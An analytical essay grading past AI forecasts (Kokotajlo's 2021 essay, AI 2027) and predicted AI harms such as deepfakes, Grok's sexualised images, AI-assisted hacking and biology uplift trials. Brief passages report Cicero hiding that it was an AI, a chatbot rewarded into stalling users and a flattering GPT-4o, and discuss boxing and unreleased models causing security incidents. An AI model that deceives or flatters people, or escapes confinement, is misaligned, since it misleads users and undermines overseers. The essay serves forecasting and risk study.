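Drexler's forecast looks wrong as a description of the technology but much more accurate as a description of what customers buy. An insurer that sends claims to a model through an API is buying a limited service and paying by use, and it matters little to the insurer that the same model can do unrelated tasks.

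All three accounts mostly cover how autonomous and how general a system would be. They cover much less about who would use it and who would pay for it, and a reader of any of them would have struggled to predict a free chatbot that helps with homework and shows advertisements.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gave far more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote the essay more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and continued in this way to 2026.

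The result is a chain of conditional forecasts told as a story. Even if each of the five years had an 80% chance of being roughly right given the years before it, the chance that the whole story would be roughly right is only about 33%. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that did better.

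Ten of his main claims divide fairly cleanly into claims about capability and claims about form.

| Claim | Year in the essay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Companies train large models further so that they can answer questions and chat | 2022 | Right |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | Disputed |
| Models improve by working for longer before they answer | 2025 | Right |
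| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Early: it happened in 2022, with a caveat |
| AI assistants can do serious economic work | 2026 | Right |
| **Form** | | |
| Chatbots are mainly for fun, and growth slows once their fans have signed up | 2022–24 | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, mostly for practical help | 2026 | Right about the purpose, too low on the number |
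| AI companions play video games with their users | 2026 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda helps divide the internet into hostile territories | 2024–26 | Mostly wrong |
| Countries have patchy, poorly enforced rules on AI propaganda | 2026 | Roughly right, but vague |

He did better on capability, as did the forecasters in Wise's and Arb's collections. Ten hand-picked claims can't give a reliable success rate, but an outside grader who examined more claims had the same impression. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post, scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The post gives totals of eight and six for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring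 and relied mostly on intuition, so small differences don't mean much.

Graders disagree about some of the claims. Kokotajlo predicted that there would be no substantially bigger models in 2024. The forum post lists this among his most impressive predictions, but the journalist Clara Collier counts it as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year. Both assessments could be right, since Kokotajlo didn't define "substantially".

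Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him and found it frighteningly accurate overall. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander had just helped write Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

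#### Assistants and video games

Kokotajlo correctly named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant, but he was wrong about how companies would develop assistants. He expected them to train language models on many games, beginning with Diplomacy. They mostly used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead. An AI system called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, but Kokotajlo recalls that its makers hid from the other players that it was an AI, because people who knew might have tricked it.

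The games also led him to predict a product that never caught on, a companion that would play video games with its user and chat about them. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business. Most video games require a model to process a lot of visual information, which is expensive, and being able to play Minecraft would bring OpenAI little extra revenue.

Forecasters could have checked in a few minutes whether a subscription would cover the cost of running an AI companion. Suppose the companion costs $1 an hour to run and a keen player uses it for 40 hours a month. A $20 monthly subscription would then lose $20 a month on each such player. These figures are invented, and nobody in 2021 knew the real ones, but a rough guess would have been enough to raise doubts.

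He was wrong about the early purpose of chatbots too. He predicted that people would pay for them in 2022 because they were fun, and that by 2024 most people who wanted one would already have one. The forum post ranks the 2024 prediction among the worst in the essay. But he also predicted that by 2026 people would mostly ask chatbots for practical help, such as checking a cover letter or ordering toothpaste, and that the same product would serve as both assistant and companion. This describes well how people were using ChatGPT by 2025.

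One small detail of his forecast was close to what later happened. In his scenario for 2024, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, notices that it has started stalling to keep people talking, and adjusts the reward. In 2025, OpenAI accidentally made a version of GPT-4o flattering by rewarding it for users' thumbs-up ratings, and quickly withdrew it.

#### Propaganda and regulation

Much of the essay is about persuasion. Kokotajlo expected political campaigns to train models on whether their messages changed people's opinions, and expected chatbots to nudge their users towards approved views. He predicted that by 2026 the internet would be divided into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He also expected religious conservatives to have their own email program, social network and payment system.

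He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on this. A year earlier he had been less sure, and half-joked in a comment on the forum post that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social might mean his forecast was on track. He still thinks the effect could be large but hidden, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Politics seems to explain the miss better. In 2021 many technology companies were moderating posts in ways that conservatives resented, and Kokotajlo assumed that they would continue and use AI to do it more effectively. Several of them became more neutral instead, and some moved towards Trump. He also points to the technical difficulty of training a model to persuade people. The company has to measure whether people have been persuaded, which is much harder than counting clicks.

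His forecast of regulation was more successful but less informative. He predicted that rules might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or the reverse. American states' differing laws on election deepfakes fit this fairly well, but differing laws are a safe guess in a country with fifty state legislatures. He also correctly foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024, and they began in 2022.

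In the interview, Kokotajlo denies that he overestimates how fast things happen in the physical world, and mentions that he had predicted no self-driving cars. But Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless taxis by then. His essay had described driverless cars as nowhere near in 2023, so his prediction was more cautious than accurate.

### The first part of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence within about two and a half years. We can now check its chapters on 2025 and 2026.

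In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He also described why a scenario made only of the most likely events for each month would be too ordinary. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, leaving it out is the best guess for any single month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Similarly, a forecaster who always picks the most likely next product will never predict a surprise hit.

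Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the 2025 chapter with what happened. Most of its claims about products held up:

- **Personal assistants.** The scenario had companies advertising agents that could order a burrito and check with the user before buying, but few people using them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and it did struggle to win users.
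- **Coding agents.** The scenario expected specialised agents to begin changing programmers' work while the public paid little attention. Claude Code was earning at an annual rate of more than $500 million by September 2025.
- **Workplace chat.** The scenario had people giving coding agents instructions through office messaging programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't think this was especially common.
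- **The leading company.** OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead was more like zero to two months.

This is a good record, but the test was fairly easy. The mid-2025 chapter of AI 2027 looked only a few months ahead, and OpenAI already had Operator, an agent that could use a web browser. AI 2027 acknowledges that some of its other passages were already true when they were written. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was a harder test, because the products it described barely existed at the time.

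AI 2027 overestimated the speed of progress. Its authors estimated that, on its numerical predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, it predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

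The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The results also depend on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 66% of the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind that graph.

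By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The update attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on one important measure.

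### Errors of pace and errors of form

A forecast that is wrong only about pace is fairly easy to correct, because someone who planned around it can move the dates and keep the plan. *AI 2027* places some events 24 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those events would happen about 37 months after publication, at 75% about 32 months, and at 90% about 27 months.

A company that is wrong about the form a technology will take needs a different plan, not just a different schedule. If it expected coding agents in 2025 and they arrived in 2026, it would have hired the right engineers a year too early. But a company that expected video-game companions would have bought game licences and had nothing to sell.

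Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers about two years earlier, but he still described the same kind of AI, used for the same purpose inside the same kind of company. His median date was late 2029 at the start of the year, mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and November 2027 by August.

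Errors in timing and errors in form aren't fully separate, because different parts of a forecast can come true at different speeds. If revenue arrives early and reliable agents arrive late, no single change to the timeline corrects both, and companies in 2026 will be selling a different mix of products from the one in the story. A delay can also give competitors and legislators time to change the form a technology takes.

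Most published evaluations of AI forecasts are about the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own, with the results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
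| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

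The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis.

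Todd partly blames the mistake of expecting scores to rise by the same number of points in each period. If a score is doubling, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. He also wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

Forecasters could be too cautious about capabilities, but not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove much too high. He and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he thinks they were right.

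None of the questions in the table is about form. The revenue forecast would have scored the same whether OpenAI and Anthropic earned their $100 billion from office software, companions or advertisements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey that similarly aimed to find out how fast AI had progressed and whether people had predicted it. Such questions are popular because a benchmark score is much easier to check than a claim about what people mainly use a product for.

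When graders do include questions of form, they find mistakes that they would not find from the numbers alone. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one was clearly wrong, that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade away. This is an error of form because whether a model is open-source affects who runs it, who pays for it and who answers for its mistakes.

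Short-range forecasts aren't reliably accurate either. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The share that were fully right, 48%, is close to the 45% that Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener for predictions made more than thirty years ahead. Forecasters presumably choose questions that seem interesting for the period they are forecasting, so one-year forecasts aren't necessarily easy.

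### Why safety researchers didn't expect wide release

For years, people who worried about advanced AI debated whether a superhuman system could talk or hack its way out of a sealed computer. Many expected its makers to keep it away from the internet. *Superintelligence* discusses this kind of confinement, often called boxing, at length.

In the forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a member of this community admits to not having foreseen that companies would release increasingly capable general models to the public, connect them to the internet and make money from them. The writer thinks an earlier warning would have let people start preparing sooner for industry-wide safety tests that can trigger a slowdown.

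The post suggests checking forecasts for worlds that don't make sense. For example, it would be strange if general AI were useful and profitable but companies with investors to satisfy chose not to sell it. A forecaster can spot this contradiction without knowing how the models will work. The same check would have helped with the writer's pandemic forecast, in which hospitals were crowded but people kept going to restaurants as usual.

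One reader replied that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had predicted this in a 2015 paper. They argued that companies would have financial reasons to deploy AI as soon as they developed it, which made boxing (confining an AI to limit its effect on the outside world) much less useful. Sotala repeated the argument in a 2018 book chapter.

This looks like a failure of attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that a company earns nothing from a system it never uses. Others could have checked that reasoning at the time, so the forecast was more than one guess among many that happened to be right. Attention to costs could also have prevented Kokotajlo's mistake about the video-game companion.

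Thane (2025), a forum commenter, asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions in 2021 or had just been watching the right things when few other people were. Kokotajlo replied that watching the right things is the best way to make good predictions. He remembered people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that his story seemed about right. If his memory is right, a forecaster in 2021 could have learned a lot by asking them what they expected to build, although OpenAI's staff still underestimated ChatGPT a year later.

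Other parts of the form were probably impossible to foresee. Nobody could have worked out from the properties of language models that Musk would buy Twitter, or how far technology companies would change their politics. According to the forum post, it would also have been hard to predict today's chatbots before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Before then, few people expected AI to become so general while it was still so unreliable.

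Attention therefore seems most useful for predicting who will want to sell a technology and who could afford to buy it, and much less useful for predicting politics and fashion. Even a clear incentive supported only a fairly broad forecast. Someone who read Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2015 could have expected companies to release general AI early, but could not have predicted that it would take the form of a free chat page.

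### Models that stay inside companies

Wide release of the strongest models may not last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who described an argument inside the two companies about their strongest models. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

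In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its newest model to itself in January 2027, officially because the model is dangerous but really because the company wants to focus on its own research. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, one reader objected that the public seemed to be getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies did. By November the scenario looked much more accurate on this point, which is a reason to be careful about marking a forecast about deployment as wrong before its date.

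A model kept internal would not be in a sealed box, because its makers would want it to write code and run experiments, which requires access to important computers. Mills reports that unreleased models had already caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

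Mills describes the possibility that companies could keep the models to themselves and sell products based on them for work in business, science and mathematics. A drug company might then buy a list of promising molecules without sending a message to the model that found them. To the customer, this would seem similar to Drexler's services, but the system behind them would be closer to Bostrom's genie.

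Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument makes a complete end to public releases seem unlikely, because training is extremely expensive and a company that holds back could lose customers to one that doesn't. But the argument is weaker than it was in 2015, because companies no longer have to release a new model to use it, though their incentive to use it is as strong as ever. If a model makes its owner's research much faster, the company benefits without selling it, and scarce computing power may be worth more for research than for serving customers.

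Internal use would also make the next form harder to predict. Forecasters have learned a great deal from watching what early users do with a technology, but outsiders will see very little if those users all work for the company that built it. Those users would also be unrepresentative of the public, as were the Bell Labs staff who liked the Picturephone.

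## Which predicted AI harms appeared, and in what form

Forecasts of harm are harder to score than forecasts of products because most are warnings. A warning usually states that something could happen, without a date or a probability, so it can't strictly be wrong. But it normally describes the form of the harm: who would cause it, how, and to whom. The table compares five warnings about AI with a measure of what followed.

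| Warning | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will mass-produce disinformation (2019) | Misuse that OpenAI found while releasing GPT-2 | Minimal |
| Fake videos will deceive voters (2019) | A count of fake videos online | 96% were pornography |
| AI will disrupt the elections of 2024 | 78 known uses of AI in those elections | Half weren't meant to deceive, and the rest would have been cheap to make without AI |
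| AI will make cyberattacks more frequent by improving existing methods (2024–25) | Incidents known to the UK's cyber agency in autumn 2026 | A marked rise, using existing methods |
| AI will help beginners do dangerous biology | A randomised laboratory trial in 2025 | No significant difference |

### Fake news, pornography and election advertisements

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version. It worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, according to its report on the decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). This was a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes a system in steps and studies the possible harms in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over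 nine months.

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse while it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, which helped persuade it to publish the two largest versions. That finding is weak evidence on its own, because a propagandist who used GPT-2 well would have produced text that nobody recognised as GPT-2's. Evidence from later years is more informative. In 2023 Meta openly released LLaMA, a far more powerful language model, and several news outlets reported fears of a deluge of misinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion using LLaMA or any other language model.

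The other fear of 2019 was *deepfakes*, which are videos, pictures or recordings that AI has altered or invented so that a real person seems to do or say something. That year Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, although many people had expected politicians to be the main victims. Its report, *The State of Deepfakes*, says the four largest sites for these videos had 134 million views, though the oldest such site dated only from February 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* adds that every pornographic video in the count was of a woman. All the dedicated sites carried advertising, so they presumably made money.

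A count of videos is good evidence of what people wanted to make, but it doesn't measure harm. One well-timed political fake could do more harm than a thousand videos that few people watch.

A much larger case of the same kind came around New Year 2026. Users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the network's chatbot, to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. At that rate, Grok would have passed Deeptrace's total for the whole internet in under an hour and a half, although Deeptrace counted videos, which are much harder to make than pictures. X restricted the feature within weeks, after several governments objected.

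Most tools available in 2019 needed about 250 pictures of the victim, and the user then had to find somewhere to post the video. On X, the photographs, the tool and the audience were in one place. Someone who had read Deeptrace's report could have predicted who the victims would be without knowing how newer image models work. But it would have been hard to foresee that a large company would build the tool into a social network and let it publish the results itself.

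Election deepfakes have been less harmful than people feared, at least so far. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by WIRED, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of the 22 uses by candidates or their supporters for campaigning, 19 seemed to be attempts to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the other 39 cases.

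Some argue that propagandists have enough content but struggle to distribute it. AI lowers the cost of producing a false story but not of spreading it, and the people who believe the story mostly agree with its message already, so a crude edit is good enough for them. During the American campaign, the News Literacy Project found crude edits made without AI, known as "cheap fakes", seven times as often as AI-generated content.

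Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion seems broadly right, but they had predicted before the elections that AI wouldn't cause a wave of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. Their evidence also leaves out undetected fakes. The German Marshall Fund, which began collecting cases in September 2023, listed 133 rather than 78, so the count depends on who compiles the list.

AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of 2026. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to one count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, mainly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. Some of the advertisements used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave.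 By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it.

These figures fit the argument about distribution fairly well, because the campaigns had to buy their audience. But they also show that having to buy an audience does little to stop somebody with money. The warnings of 2019 were about cheap text that would spread by itself, whereas these campaigns bought expensive airtime and filled it with cheap video. The spending figures don't measure how many of the advertisements were deceptive or how many votes they changed.

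State laws were a weak obstacle to political deepfakes. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) points out that most of them only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that legislators will be addressing "yesterday's problems" because the technology moves so fast.

### Hacking

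The best forecast of form among these cases came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years by improving existing techniques. The agency expected AI to help unskilled criminals most with deceptive messages, since a language model doesn't make the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give such messages away. In 2019, OpenAI had named impersonation by email as one of the three misuses it feared from GPT-2, so that part of its warning was sound, even though fake news got more attention.

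In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected most attackers to adapt commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI tools sold for testing an organisation's defences. It also predicted more attacks on known flaws in systems whose owners hadn't installed the fixes. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still have to be involved.

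On November 24, 2026, the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using agents built to test defences, and running them on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. But the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

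A familiar kind of attack can become a serious problem when it gets cheaper to carry out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in is worth $5,000 to a criminal and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so each attempt is worth $5 on average. A criminal who values an hour at $20 won't spend an hour on an attempt, but would profit from using an AI agent that costs $1 per attempt. Organisations that criminals used to ignore could therefore become worth attacking, even if the flaws in their systems haven't changed.

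The forecasts closely match the outcome on the attackers' tools and methods. They deserve slightly less credit for predicting more attacks, because that was a fairly safe guess. The agency also gave no figure for the rise and was judging its own forecast. The timing was late for the first assessment, which covered only the period to about the end of 2025.

Even a specialist agency may need months to notice a rise in AI-assisted attacks. On November 3 the agency's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported then that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency announced that AI-assisted attacks had increased, and dated the increase to September.

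The forecast about fully automated attacks may turn out to be wrong. On December 1 the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. It called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Solving a test doesn't show that the models could successfully attack an organisation that is watching its network, and the agents that criminals used in the autumn were noisy and easy to detect. Still, attacks in 2027 may not follow the autumn's pattern. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will change attackers' speed and scale much more than their goals. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that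 the agency's chief thinks such attacks are likely by 2028, but it is too early to check that forecast.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Another warning is that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out, from their tests, that the models would give beginners meaningful help.

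AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

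Laboratory work is different, because a person has to do it by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

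The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed them. The difference could easily be due to chance, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

The AI group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

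Unusually, other researchers collected forecasts of this trial's result in advance. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecast of how many people would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
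| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst on both numbers, which fits Wise's finding that knowledge of a subject does little for forecasts about it. But they were perhaps the most accurate about AI itself. Their forecasts imply that it would make success about 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do with or without AI. (The groups were small, so another 17 virologists might have answered differently.)

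The trial's result supports only limited conclusions. Hong and colleagues had expected far more than the nine successes they saw in total. They calculated that, with so few, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. The models dated from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

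A later analysis suggests that the age of the models mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on one task with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the relevant part of this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had finished with a workable plan. Many of the others failed because the AI had advised them badly.

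Twelve people went on to complete that task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so poor manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect. That seems likely, though nobody knows how much larger the effect would be.

The trial is also only loosely connected to the danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk, and the forecasters seem to have thought the distance was considerable. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, was 0.3% before the results came out and 0.2% afterwards. When Parry and colleagues asked them to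 imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, their estimate rose only to 0.7%.

### How a capability becomes a common harm

When harms from AI have become common, four conditions have usually been present. People had access to the capability, somebody gained from using it harmfully, the cost was low, and there was a way for the harm to reach its victims.

| Case | Access | Somebody gains | Low cost | Channel to victims | Outcome |
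|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common |
| Hacking with agents, late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rising |
| Mass disinformation by language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it was cheap before | Weak | Little evidence of it |
| AI election advertisements, 2026 | Yes | Yes | To make, but not to show | Yes, for a price | Common, with unknown effects |
| Faked call from President Biden, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Happened once |
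| Beginners producing a dangerous virus | Partial | Very few people | No | Uncertain | No known case |

Whether the attacker has to repeat the work for each victim seems to distinguish the cases better than low cost does, because AI has made almost every kind of digital work cheaper. Suppose a fake video of a politician costs $300 to make by hand and a million people watch it. The production cost is 0.03 cents per viewer, so making the video free would hardly change how many people it reaches. A fake nude picture of a classmate has one victim. Few people would pay $300 for one, but many will make one if it is free and takes a few seconds.

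Breaking into computers is more like the second case, because each target needs its own search for weaknesses. Fraud is probably similar. Four of WIRED's 78 cases were scams that used fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan set these apart because a more convincing video might help a swindler. A forecaster could use the rough rule that AI will increase a harm most where attackers previously had to spend time on each victim.

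The four conditions don't explain what happened after the faked Biden call. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of the president's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician from New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. All four conditions were present and others could have copied the method immediately, but *Not the AI election* noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

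The likeliest explanation is the punishment. The political consultant who commissioned the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Someone who thought there was even a 1% chance of a similar fine would have to count it as an expected cost of $60,000, which is rather more than $1. The cost of a harmful use therefore has to include the risk of getting caught. That risk is high for an American consultant with a name and an office, and much lower for a hacker in another country or an anonymous account on X. (It is also possible that other consultants simply doubted that the call had worked.)

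The conditions don't explain timing very well either. By January 2024 all kinds of attackers were already using AI to some extent, and crime was as profitable then as it is now. Yet the marked rise in Britain began in September 2026. Before then, attackers probably lacked an agent that could run an attack without much help. A forecaster who looked only at motives and channels would have expected the rise about two years too soon.

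A harm does not always require an attacker. The flattery and loneliness associated with some chatbots came from companies trying to please their customers. The companies gained, but not from the harm, so a forecaster who looked only for people with bad intentions would have missed these cases.

### Harms that have not appeared

The four conditions are useful mainly for harms that spread because many people find them worthwhile, and some of the worst risks don't spread that way. An army already has money and weapons, and it can use AI to choose targets even if nobody could sell the system at a profit. Secrecy would also keep much of the evidence from forecasters. A few people planning a deliberate attack don't need it to be cheap or repeatable, because they may intend to do it only once. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory could cause serious damage before it becomes a product.

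The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that these risks are low. If AI brought a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the four years since ChatGPT's release without one would be 0.98^4, or about 92%. If the yearly chance were only 0.1%, it would be about 99.6%. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 52%.

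Forecasts of common harms are easier to check. If a warning implies thousands of cases a year, a year or two with almost none should count heavily against it. The 2024 record on election deepfakes is therefore useful evidence about the forecasts. A 2028 without a large outbreak would be very weak evidence about the 0.3% estimate, because even if the true chance were ten times as high, there would be a 97% chance of no outbreak.

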